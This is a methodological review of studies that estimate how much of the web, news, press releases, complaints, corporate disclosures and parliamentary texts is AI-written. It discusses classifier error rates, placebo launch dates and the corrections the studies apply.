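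Even modest imitation could affect word-frequency estimates. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences, and people then start using it 50% more often, which is about the typical peak increase for the 36 words. It would then appear in 1.5% of human sentences. A researcher who still assumed 1% would estimate an AI share of 5.6% in a collection with no AI text. If the word appeared in 2.8% of all sentences in another collection, the researcher would estimate 20%, when the true share was about 15%. If people instead avoided the word, the estimate would be too low.

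The effect of imitation is harder to judge for trained classifiers, which use much more than a few words that language models overuse. The podcast studies measured speech, so they don't show how much unassisted writing has changed or how many more essays Pangram would flag as a result.

### Flat lines and false launch dates

Comparing the share of text that a classifier flags in each of several years before ChatGPT's launch shows how much its false-positive rate normally varies. Data from a single year can't show this, and may also hide a trend that was already under way.

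Researchers can also repeat their whole analysis with a false launch date. For example, they can pretend that ChatGPT appeared in November 2018, measure the false-positive rate on earlier documents, and estimate AI use in 2019. Any substantial estimate must be an error. Repeating this for many dates shows how large a false rise the method tends to produce. Yakura and colleagues tried 28 false dates. For words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, the yearly growth rate (on a logarithmic scale) changed by an average of 0.0004 at the false dates, compared with 0.033 at the real launch.

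A test with a false date needs to use the same measure as the estimate. Askitas (2025), in *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication*, found that words in economics abstracts became 0.089 letters longer on average after ChatGPT, but found no change after a false date of March 2018. When GPT-3.5 rewrote all the abstracts after the false date, words became 0.513 letters longer. Rewriting 16% of the abstracts was enough to match the real change, so 16% is a rough estimate of AI use.

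Askitas also trained a classifier, whose average score rose from 13% to 32%, but did not test it with a false date. The 13% baseline comes from the same years as the classifier's training data, so it may be too low for new abstracts. The paper also dates ChatGPT's release to March 2023, about three months late, and reports an increase of 19 percentage points with a 95% interval of 7.9 to 12.0. The word-length result is therefore more convincing than the classifier result.

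A real rise in AI use should also begin a plausible time after ChatGPT's launch. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* reports that the estimated AI share in scientific papers began to rise sharply about five months after the launch, which fits the time needed to write and post a paper. Journals should show a longer delay because, as *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) points out, an article published in 2023 may have been finished before ChatGPT was available.

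Flat estimates before ChatGPT's launch and tests with false launch dates can rule out many long-running trends as the cause of a rise, but not changes that began with the launch, such as people imitating ChatGPT's style in their own writing.

### Comparison groups and returning authors

A comparison group with little reason to use AI can help to detect changes that affect everyone. Suppose the flagged share rises from 2% to 12% in the group being studied and from 2% to 3% in the comparison group. Subtracting the second rise from the first, which economists call difference-in-differences, leaves 9 percentage points. If the comparison group's rise came from false positives, and the studied group's false-positive rate rose by the same amount, the subtraction removes the error. If the comparison group's rise came from AI use, the subtraction removes real use and the result is too low.

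A group with no reason to use AI is hard to find. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares papers from English-speaking and other countries, adjusting for journal, subfield and number of authors. This can show where AI use grew faster, but not the total amount of use, because scientists in both groups had access to ChatGPT. The nearly flat estimate for peer reviews at Nature portfolio journals is a more useful comparison, because it suggests that reviewers in general had not suddenly started using different adjectives.

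Following the same authors over time removes the effect of new authors joining a collection. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* examines ten experienced reporters who had published both before and after ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of their earlier articles but 40% of those from 2025, so their natural writing style probably doesn't explain the flags. However, the team chose these reporters because Pangram had already flagged at least three of their recent articles, so the 40% can't be used to estimate how many reporters use AI. To estimate that, researchers would need to choose authors because they published before ChatGPT's launch, without looking at their later scores.

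Another mistake is to treat an author's first flagged document as the moment they started using AI. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines this problem in research on whether AI helps scientists publish more. Scientists are more likely to have a paper flagged in months when they publish several, and by definition, they have no flagged papers before the first. Their output will therefore seem to jump at the first flag, even if AI makes no difference. To correct for this, the study compares each author with others who published the same number of papers that month but had never had one flagged. Output still rose more among the flagged authors, and the same test on papers from before ChatGPT did not show this effect.

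Researchers can also keep the mix of documents fixed. They calculate the flagged share for each type of document, then combine these shares using the same weights every year. In the example with news articles and product pages, using the original weights would keep the false-positive rate at 1.8%. This only corrects for changes in characteristics that researchers have recorded, so it wouldn't help if the product pages had started using a new template.

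### New text known to be human

The most direct solution is to measure the false-positive rate on recent text known to be written without AI. Such text is now scarce, because documents posted online rarely come with proof of how they were written. Asking authors isn't enough, since some won't admit to using AI. Ren and colleagues discussed the problem with leading companies in the field and know of no solution except paying people to write under conditions that make their work verifiable.

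Researchers could get this evidence by supervising people as they write the kind of document being surveyed, either in a room without internet access or in an editor that records every change. The AITDNA dataset already includes 95 such texts, but Pangram's reported results don't separate them from partly AI-written ones, so the results don't give a false-positive rate.

About 100 supervised texts would be enough to tell a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 12%, since a classifier would be expected to flag two texts at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. An 80% chance of telling 2% from 3% would take about 1,700 texts, so small rises, which are the easiest to produce by accident, also take the most texts to check.

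Ren and colleagues caution that paid writing may differ from what people normally write. A report written in an hour for a researcher may be shorter and less polished than one that a company spent weeks revising. Exams could help, because schools and universities supervised them before ChatGPT too. Researchers could transcribe handwritten answers from 2019 and 2026 in the same way and run one classifier on both sets. If the questions and students were similar and the classifier flagged a larger share of the 2026 answers, that would be good evidence that human writing had become more like AI text.

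## How much of the public web is AI-written

Studies published in 2026 put the AI-written share of the public web at anywhere from about 10% to about 50%. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center estimated about 10%, and Visokay and colleagues about 24%. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at about 35%, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts it at about 50%. The figures differ mainly because the teams counted different things.

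| Study | Documents counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, but only pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in all languages, with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, but only pages entirely in English | 32.8% |
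| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | English articles published in the first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

Leaving out old pages raises the Pew figure from 10% to 35%, so much of the spread between estimates comes from whether they count all pages or only newer ones. Pew's 35% is not directly comparable to the 35% from Dolezal's team, because the two cover different periods. Pew's covers pages dated from December 2022 to July 2026, including 2023, when AI text was much rarer, so the share among the newest of those pages is probably well above 35%. Dolezal's team measured pages that were new about a year before those.

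### New pages in the Internet Archive

Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of webpages. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they aimed to draw 10,000 addresses that the archive had first saved that month, with no more than one from any host. They took the longest paragraph of each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran Pangram 3 on it. The share labelled AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from about zero before ChatGPT's launch to about 35%.

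The team did not correct for the classifier's mistakes. False positives can't matter much, since Pangram flagged almost no text from before ChatGPT's launch. Missed AI text could matter more. Pangram made no errors in the team's tests on texts over 50 words, but those tests used only 20 AI texts at each length, too few to exclude a miss rate of several percent. If Pangram missed 10% of AI text, correcting for that would raise the 35% estimate to 39%.

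The sampling has larger effects. A page written in 2015 but first saved in 2025 counts as new, which lowers the estimate. Taking one page per host stops sites that publish thousands of articles from dominating the sample, but it also gives small sites, where AI text is more common, as much weight as national newspapers.

### New articles

Graphite, a search-marketing firm, took 55,400 English pages dated between January 2020 and March 2026 from Common Crawl. Each had at least 100 words and a hidden label identifying it to search engines as an article. Graphite ran three commercial classifiers (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on every article. It counted an article as "primarily AI-generated" under Pangram or Copyleaks if that classifier attributed most of the text to AI, and under GPTZero if the article was labelled AI or mixed. It then averaged the three classifiers' results for each quarter.

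On 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's launch, the false-positive rate was 1.4% for GPTZero and 1.8% for both Pangram and Copyleaks. To measure misses, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each write 2,000 articles from short summaries of older ones. GPTZero missed 0.1% of these on average, Pangram 1.4% and Copyleaks 2.0%. Correcting for both kinds of error with the Rogan-Gladen method would only change the latest figure from 49.9% to 49.6%.

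Pangram's false-positive rates are suspiciously high, since it flags far fewer old pages in other studies. Graphite appears to have used copies from March 2026, so an article dated 2021 may have been rewritten with AI since then. Counting the old articles that all three classifiers flagged would test this. If the classifiers' mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly flag less than one article in 15,700.

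The classifiers probably miss a larger share of AI articles in ordinary use than they did in the tests, because all the test articles came from a plain request to a model. Graphite acknowledges that it didn't test AI drafts that a person had edited. If the classifiers caught only 80% of AI articles in practice, the AI share would be about 62%.

Graphite's sample of articles leaves out most shops, forums and government pages, so its 50% result doesn't mean that half of all new web text is AI-written. Publishers add the article label mainly to attract search traffic, and people who write for search engines have an unusually strong reason to use cheap text.

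### Whole websites

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites instead of pages. Its method takes 15 pages from a site, scores each with Binoculars, and feeds the spread of the scores into a second, simpler classifier, which decides whether the site's text is mostly AI-written. The method missed 1.5% of AI sites when trained on 15 pages per site, compared with 15.2% when trained on one. The false-positive rate on human sites from 2014 was 0.12%.

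Mostly AI-written sites made up 2.0% of the sites first saved in the second half of 2022. The share reached 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then dipped, and was 20.9% for January to July 2026.

The dip doesn't show that people stopped making AI websites, because the method misses some of them. In September 2026, He and Govindan built 67 sites with Wix, a commercial website builder that writes the text automatically, and their method caught none of them. It also missed every test site written by GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. When they replaced Binoculars with Pangram, the method caught all 67 Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000 with Pangram and about $300 with Binoculars. They therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

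New sites account for only part of the rise in AI-like text. Among 34,172 sites with several pages from both before and after ChatGPT's launch, 14% had clearly more AI-like scores on the later pages. With the dates shuffled at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test.

### The fullest correction so far

Visokay and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error and allowed the error rates to vary between kinds of page. They analysed 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains, in 71 crawls from January 2019 to August 2026. Thirty crawls date from before 2022 and serve as controls, because almost every page flagged as AI-written in them should be a false positive.

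The team ranked domains by PageRank to include enough pages from the web's best-known sites. A domain's PageRank rises with the number of links it receives, and links from well-linked domains count for more. The team divided the ranking into six tiers, took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the others, and then picked random pages within each domain. They ran Open Pangram on all the pages and Binoculars on those containing English.

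With thresholds set to flag 1% of human text in standard test sets, both classifiers flagged much more than that on the control pages.

| Control pages | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only, all | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| English-only, .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| English-only, under 900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
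| English-only, best-linked tier | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Bilingual pages make up a quarter of the total, so the 28.5% false-positive rate on them matters a great deal. If 20% of these pages contain AI text and Open Pangram detects 90% of those, it would flag about 41% of bilingual pages, twice the true share. A researcher who corrected for false positives using the advertised rate of 1% would estimate an AI share of 45%. Even a small error in the measured rate has a large effect. The same 41% would imply an AI share of about 25% if the true false-positive rate were 25%, and about 15% if it were 32%.

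The team measured sensitivity, the share of AI-written text that a classifier detects, on labelled test sets. Excluding texts from the collection used to train Open Pangram lowered its measured sensitivity to fully AI-written English text from 89.9% to 72.5%. Including them would have made the final estimate about a fifth too low. For other languages, the team had only one test set, written by models from around 2023. Open Pangram, the free classifier, detected 36.3% of it. Pangram 4 detected 70.8%, so the text was detectable and Open Pangram was weak at detecting it.

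The statistical model sorts pages by language, length, domain ending and PageRank tier, which gives 394 combinations. Let $\theta$ be the AI share in one combination. If classifiers A and B make their mistakes independently, the chance that both flag a page is

$$P(\text{both flag})=\theta\,S_A S_B+(1-\theta)\,F_A F_B$$

Similar formulas give the chances that only A flags it, only B does, or neither does. With a single classifier, the formulas reduce to the equation behind the Rogan-Gladen correction. Fitting the model means finding the AI shares and error rates that together best explain the flags in all 71 crawls and the results on the test sets.

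The model also allows each error rate to shift once, after 2021. Before fitting it, the team assumed that large shifts were unlikely. A typical shift would move a false-positive rate of 4.5% to about 2.8% or 7.2%, and a sensitivity of 72.5% to about 67% or 77%. The team then weighted each combination by its number of pages in the whole crawl, because the sample overrepresents pages from well-linked sites by design.

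For August 2026, the result is 23.6%, with a 95% interval from 22.9% to 24.4%.

| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| English-only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| Best-linked tier | 11.6% |
| Least-linked tier | 27.5% |

Differences in the mix of pages explain little of the gap between domain endings. If every ending had the same mix of languages, lengths and tiers, .com would still be at 26.4% and .gov at 7.5%. The two least-linked tiers, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

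The estimate for pages of 300 words or more is about twice as high as for pages under 150 words (30.2% against 15.2%), but this comparison is weaker because it depends on the classifiers catching the same share of AI text at every length. If they miss more of it on short pages, the true difference is smaller.

### How much the estimate depends on the model

The interval of 22.9% to 24.4% assumes that the model is right. The team refitted the model in 16 other ways, and in most of them the overall estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. When they assumed that error rates had not shifted after 2021, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but this version fit the data much less well.

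A pilot on a smaller sample allowed the false-positive rate to drift a little with every crawl instead of shifting once. This lowered the estimate to between 9% and 22%, depending on the amount of drift allowed. The pilot data fitted both versions about equally well, which illustrates the identification problem. An estimate of 9% would require human webpages to have become much more AI-like in a few years. There is no direct evidence of that, but the flags alone can't rule it out.

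The estimate for English-only pages is steadier. It was between 32.2% and 33.6% in nearly all versions of the model fitted to the full data, and 33.0% with no shift in error rates. The estimate for pages without English ranged from 13.3% to 22.3%. Only Open Pangram scored those pages, and the estimate depends on a guess about how well it detects text from current language models in dozens of languages.

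The model's sensitivity for English deserves more attention than the team gives it. Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, cannot exceed the sensitivity. The team reports values of up to 0.97 for Open Pangram on pages containing English, so the model's sensitivity must have been at least 97% before the shift. The reported shift lowers it to about 93%, still far above the 72.5% measured on test sets. If 72.5% were correct for webpages, the AI share of English-only pages would be about 43%, not 32.8%.

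The corrected estimate depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, because Binoculars can't check its results. Binoculars caught 34% to 73% of AI text in the English test sets, but in the model it separates human and AI webpages hardly better than chance, with a $J$ between −0.06 and 0.04. It flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged in the most recent crawls. Either Binoculars misses most AI text on the web or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. He and Govindan's tests favour the first explanation for text from the newest models. The overlap is also higher than the 3% we would expect if all of Open Pangram's flags were mistakes.

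The model also probably counts some human-written text as AI text. For 2019, it estimates an AI share of between 0.8% and 4.9% in each tier, when the true share must have been close to zero. Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 control pages. It may have missed some AI text, since Dolezal's team found that Pangram 3 failed to detect text from two older kinds of OpenAI model, but hardly anyone was publishing such text in 2019. The model's overall estimate for December 2021 was about 1.9%. If the same error persists, the true figure for August 2026 is nearer 22%.

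Some of these problems raise the estimate and others lower it, and the published interval accounts for few of them. An estimate of between a fifth and a third of pages with enough text to score is safer than 23.6%.

### Why the Pew figure is so much lower

Bestvater and colleagues used the same classifier and archive and found AI text on 10% of English pages, while Visokay's team estimated 32.8% for English-only pages. Correcting the 10% for a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72.5% raises it only to 12.6%.

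A bigger reason is that the Pew sample includes pages with hardly any text. Visokay's team dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the archive. If none of the dropped pages contained AI text, the 32.8% share among the remaining English-only pages would fall to about 19% of all English-only pages. Including bilingual pages lowers this to about 16%.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without their text requirement, Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. The Pew figure of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Sampling error can't explain the remaining gap of at least 3 points, because the Pew figure's margin of error is only about 0.6 points.

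How the two teams prepared and scored text may explain the rest. The Pew team scored all the text on a page, including menus and footers, which can dilute AI prose. Their threshold also seems to have been stricter in practice. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while the other study flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter threshold misses more AI text. If 16% of English pages contained AI text, the Pew method would report 10% if it caught about 57% of them, which is plausible for a mix of edited and fully generated text.

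The Pew team compared Open Pangram with the commercial Pangram 3.3 and got similar totals, but partly because they had chosen their threshold to match Pangram 3.3. Scoring one set of pages with both teams' thresholds, with and without menus, would show how much each choice affects the estimate.

### Where the studies agree

All the studies found little or no AI text before ChatGPT and a large increase afterwards. Error alone would be unlikely to produce such a large increase. The other page counts depend mainly on classifiers from Pangram Labs, but GPTZero and Copyleaks also show the increase in Graphite's data.

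Across the studies, AI text is also much more common in new pages than in the web as a whole, and more common on commercial sites than on institutional ones. In the Pew samples from 2026, Open Pangram flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The .edu and .gov rates are much lower than in Visokay's study and hard to distinguish from false positives. The .gov figure comes from about five flagged pages out of 669.

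It is less clear how often people come across this text. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and in 44% of them at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly AI-written site. Graphite reports that AI articles largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different searches, search engines and definitions of AI text.

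### Is growth speeding up or flat?

Visokay's team estimates that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. According to Graphite, the AI share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years, then stayed around 50% for five quarters.

The AI-written share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles stays flat, because new pages keep replacing or outnumbering old ones. But a flat share of new articles doesn't easily explain why the overall share grew faster in the later period. New pages raise the overall share only to the extent that they contain more AI text than existing pages. That gap averaged roughly 30 points in the earlier period (about 35% of new articles against 6% of all pages) and about 33 points in the later one (50% against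 17%). If pages had turned over at a constant rate, growth would have risen from 4.6 to a little over 5 points a year, but it rose to 8.1.

The results may differ because AI use rose first in articles written for search traffic and then levelled off there, while it is still rising on other kinds of page. Growth on bilingual pages sped up from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year, which fits this explanation. The archive may also be collecting new pages faster than before.

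Growth also accelerates in the raw Pew data. The flagged share of .com pages rose by about 1.9 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, from 1.6% to 5.5%, and then by 3.9 points in roughly a year, to 9.4%, so the acceleration isn't a product of Visokay's statistical model. But both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl, so a change in the classifier's error rates or in the archive could affect both results.

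That change would have to be fairly large. If growth had stayed at 4.6 points a year after January 2025, the AI share in August 2026 would have been about 18%. If Open Pangram catches 80% of AI pages and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, its false-positive rate would have had to rise by about 5 points in 19 months for 18% to appear as 23.6%.

Counts of words and punctuation give mixed evidence. On pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 6.3 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2025 and 2026, while the frequency of words associated with AI barely changed, from 24.8 to 26.0. Writers may have learned to remove those words, and newer models may use more dashes than older ones, so neither trend reliably measures growth in AI-written text.

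The AI-written share could also have grown somewhat during Graphite's plateau. Graphite's sample contains about 3,000 articles per quarter, which gives a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so a rise of a point or two a year would be easy to miss. A larger rise could go undetected if the classifiers became less sensitive. For example, if the true share rose from 50% to 58% while the classifiers went from catching 98% of AI articles to catching 85%, the flagged share would stay at about 50%. Graphite's tests on models from 2025 and 2026 make such a drop in sensitivity unlikely for fully generated articles, but not for articles that people drafted or revised with AI.

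Running a more accurate classifier on recent pages would help settle the question. Visokay's team ran Pangram 4 on only the 30 of the 71 crawls that were from before 2022, taking 670 pages from each. Taking as many from each of five recent crawls would give 3,350 pages, enough to distinguish an AI share of 18% from one of 24%.

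## How much corporate and public writing uses language models

Companies, newspapers and governments usually put a name and a date on what they publish, which makes comparing the same kind of document before and after ChatGPT's launch easier than on the open web. Estimates of language model use range from 0.3% of financial analysts' reports in 2023 and 2024 to about 24% of the text in press releases on one distribution service in 2024.

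### Complaints, press releases, job postings and the United Nations

*The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the word-frequency mixture method to four collections. These were 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (a US agency that forwards them to banks and lenders), 537,413 corporate press releases, 304.3 million job postings from sites such as LinkedIn, and 15,919 press releases from United Nations country teams. The study counted text as AI-assisted if a model had written it or substantially changed it. The estimates are shares of sentences, although the abstract describes them as shares of documents.

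| Text | Before ChatGPT | Latest estimate | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 1.5% | 17.7% (August 2024) | 16.2% |
| Press releases on Newswire | 2–3% | 23.8% (September 2024) | 21–22% |
| Press releases on PRNewswire | 2–3% | 16.5% (September 2024) | 13.5–14.5% |
| Small firms' job postings | 0–2% | 5–10% (October 2023) | 3–10% |
| UN press releases | 2.5% | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) | 11.2% |

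Liang and colleagues did not subtract the level they estimated for text from before ChatGPT, so their headline figures of 18%, 24%, 10% and 14% are slightly high if the error behind that level persisted. The 2.5% for the UN comes from the preprint's tests on purely human text.

Subtracting the level estimated for text from before ChatGPT may remove too much, however. The mixture method already allows for how often people use each word, so that level is only leftover error. In the group's earlier tests on peer reviews, the error almost disappeared once the true AI share reached 10% to 15%. For the new study, the team mixed human documents from 2022 with AI text in known proportions of up to 25%, and every estimate was within 3.3 percentage points of the true share. If real AI text resembles the test text, models wrote or substantially changed about 14% to 21% of the text in complaints. Liang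 and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound, because the method can miss heavily edited AI text.

The team sampled at most 2,000 documents a month to follow each trend, so the size of the collections adds little precision. The figure of about 10% for job postings covers only firms that post two or fewer vacancies a year, which placed 1.44 million of the 304.3 million postings, or about 0.5%. For all firms, the estimate was 3% to 4%, not far above the level before ChatGPT. The 24% for press releases comes from Newswire alone. So few Newswire releases were available after ChatGPT's launch that the team ran its detailed checks only on PRNewswire and PRWeb, where the estimates levelled off at around 15%.

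Among the small firms, younger ones used much more AI text. In October 2023, the estimate was 14.1% for firms founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980. It was 11.1% for firms with fewer employees than the median and 6.2% for larger ones. A baseline of 0% to 2% can't explain gaps of this size, but reused text might explain part of the low figure for big companies. Liang and colleagues point out that large firms may advertise the same job several times a year and have less need to update the posting. A posting written before ChatGPT contains no AI text, even if the firm's staff now use ChatGPT for other things.

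Complaints from highly urban areas contained more AI text than those from other areas (18.2% against 10.9%). The estimate was also slightly higher in areas where fewer adults have a degree (19.9% against 17.4%). These figures compare areas, so they don't show that people without degrees used AI more.

The differences between states are harder to interpret. The estimates ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, with California and New York both near 17%. Liang and colleagues suggest that smaller samples may explain the extremes, but Arkansas had 7,376 complaints, which should be enough for a fairly steady estimate if people wrote them independently. Some people may have copied a shared letter instead. If 1,000 of the Arkansas complaints were copies of one AI-written letter, they would add about 14 percentage points to the state's estimate.

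### American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* counts articles instead of sentences. The team, which included Pangram Labs staff, ran the Pangram classifier on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total.

The study has no sample of the same newspapers from before ChatGPT. The closest baseline is the opinion pages of three national papers, where Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029 pieces (0.1%) published before December 2022. At that false-positive rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes. Local papers could have a higher rate because they publish more formulaic reports, but even a rate of 1% would leave an AI share of about 8%.

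Weather reports had the highest AI scores of any topic, averaging 27.7%. News organisations generated some weather and sports reports from templates long before ChatGPT, and Pangram might flag those too. Running it on weather reports from 2021 would show whether it does. Any effect on the total would be small, since weather makes up only 0.8% of the articles.

Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7% in larger ones. When every newspaper counts equally, the gap shrinks to 8.5% against 5.0%, and the median newspapers in the two groups have shares of 2.9% and 1.8%. Most small papers therefore seem to publish little AI text, while a minority publish a lot. The flagged share also varies by owner. It was under 1% at Hearst and over 15% at Boone Newsmedia, and one chain's decision to use AI can affect many papers at once.

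Pangram flagged 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, mainly Spanish, compared with 8.0% of articles in English. To test whether machine translation could explain the difference, the team had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages and scored the translations. Translation lowered the AI scores on average, and it was much more likely to remove an AI label than to create one. Machine translation of human-written articles is therefore unlikely to explain the high rate, though the test used only one translation model.

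Among 44,803 opinion pieces that the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* and *Washington Post* published between August 2022 and September 2025, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers, and about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces were mixed rather than fully AI-generated. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for regular columnists was below 0.5%.

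The team checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Even a ban doesn't guarantee compliance. *Echoes of Automation* (2025), another study of AI text in the news, reproduces an April 2024 statement from the student newspaper at Arizona State University, which had retracted stories over AI use despite its zero-tolerance policy.

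The newspaper team also fact-checked 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Such a large difference would be surprising if Pangram's labels were mostly wrong, although newspapers with weak editing may both use more AI and make more mistakes.

### Company reports, earnings calls and analysts

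Companies' financial disclosures seem to contain much less AI text than their press releases. *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*, an article in the trade publication CommPRO, puts the AI share of new disclosure text in 2024 at up to 4.5%. Companies reuse much of the previous year's annual report, so the share of the whole document is smaller. If a company kept 80% of last year's text and a model wrote 4.5% of the rest, AI text would make up 0.9% of the report.

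Other studies also found an increase in AI text in company disclosures. *More Than Human* examined earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, in which executives present results to investors, and found that AI-generated language was widespread and becoming more common across industries. Irons, in *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure*, ran two commercial classifiers on company disclosures and found a significant increase in AI-like text around the release of GPT-4 in early 2023.

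Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes an analysis of more than 5 million sentences from the sections of US company reports that warn investors about risks. The amount classified as AI-generated rose by 38% after ChatGPT's launch, relative to the amount from 2019 to 2022. A percentage increase requires a starting level above zero, so the classifier must have flagged some sentences from those years, when almost all were human. The 38% means little without that starting level. If the classifier flagged 2% of sentences then, the share rose to 2.8%, and if it flagged 10%, the share rose to 13.8%.

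Financial analysts appear to have used very little AI text in their reports in 2023 and 2024. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pangram found AI text in 105 of 32,516 analyst reports from those years (0.3%) and labelled 29 fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 30 of the 105 would be mistakes. The researchers chose Pangram because false positives would have harmed their analysis more than misses, so the true share could be higher than 0.3%.

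### Governments, parliaments and public comments

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from six Chinese and four American official sources. Grants from Pangram's maker and from BlueDot Impact funded the work. The average share of a document's text that Pangram flagged was near zero for every source in 2021. By early 2026 it was 7% for the Chinese sources and 5% for the American ones, but the 95% intervals (2–12% and 1–11%) overlap too much to show which government uses AI more. The study also relies on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese, which has had little independent testing. The 2021 documents suggest few false positives in Chinese, but they don't show how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

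Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The averages were highest at China's internet regulator (13%), its science ministry (11%) and *Military Review*, a US Army journal (10%). Pangram found no AI text in recent announcements from the White House science office or in documents about AI in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish rules and notices. The sample included only five science office documents from 2026, so nearly half of the office's announcements could contain AI text without any being sampled. The 86 Federal Register documents are better evidence, because if more than about 3% of such documents contained AI text that Pangram could detect, it would probably have found at least one.

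In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built their own classifier and ran it on 4,209 written statements from the UK Parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one. The classifier gives every word and pair of words a weight, positive if typical of AI text and negative if typical of human text, then adds up the weights. They trained it on human texts from 2014 to mid-2021 and on AI versions that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini wrote from short summaries. The table shows the share of texts that the classifier flagged as a whole, and the share in which it flagged at least one paragraph.

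| UK, year | Whole text | Any paragraph | Sweden, session | Whole text | Any paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% | | | |
| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 2.1% | 15.5% | 2025–26, to April | 6.5% | 9.4% |

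The Swedish increase is convincing because the classifier flagged only one whole motion before ChatGPT, and about one in 15 in the latest session. The UK figures for whole texts are based on very few documents, and the 2.1% for 2026 probably represents fewer than ten statements.

The flagged share of UK paragraphs was already rising before ChatGPT, from 2.4% in 2021 to 3.5% in 2022, though that increase could be chance. If the share had kept rising at that pace with no AI use, it would have reached 5.8% in 2024 and 7.0% in 2025, close to the actual figures. Only the 2026 figure, 15.5%, is far above that trend. Suvanto and colleagues found that a stricter cut-off brought the UK false-positive rate close to zero while still classifying about 90% of statements. Applying that cut-off to every year would show how much of the earlier rise is real.

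The choice of training models could also make AI use appear to start later than it did. Suvanto's classifier was trained on text from recent models, and Nakajima and Mizuno found that detectors trained on new OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's text. If Suvanto's classifier has the same weakness, it missed much of the AI text from 2023 and 2024, and some of the later growth in detected AI use came from politicians and their staff switching to models whose text it can detect.

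When Suvanto and colleagues searched all the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", they found none that disclosed AI use.

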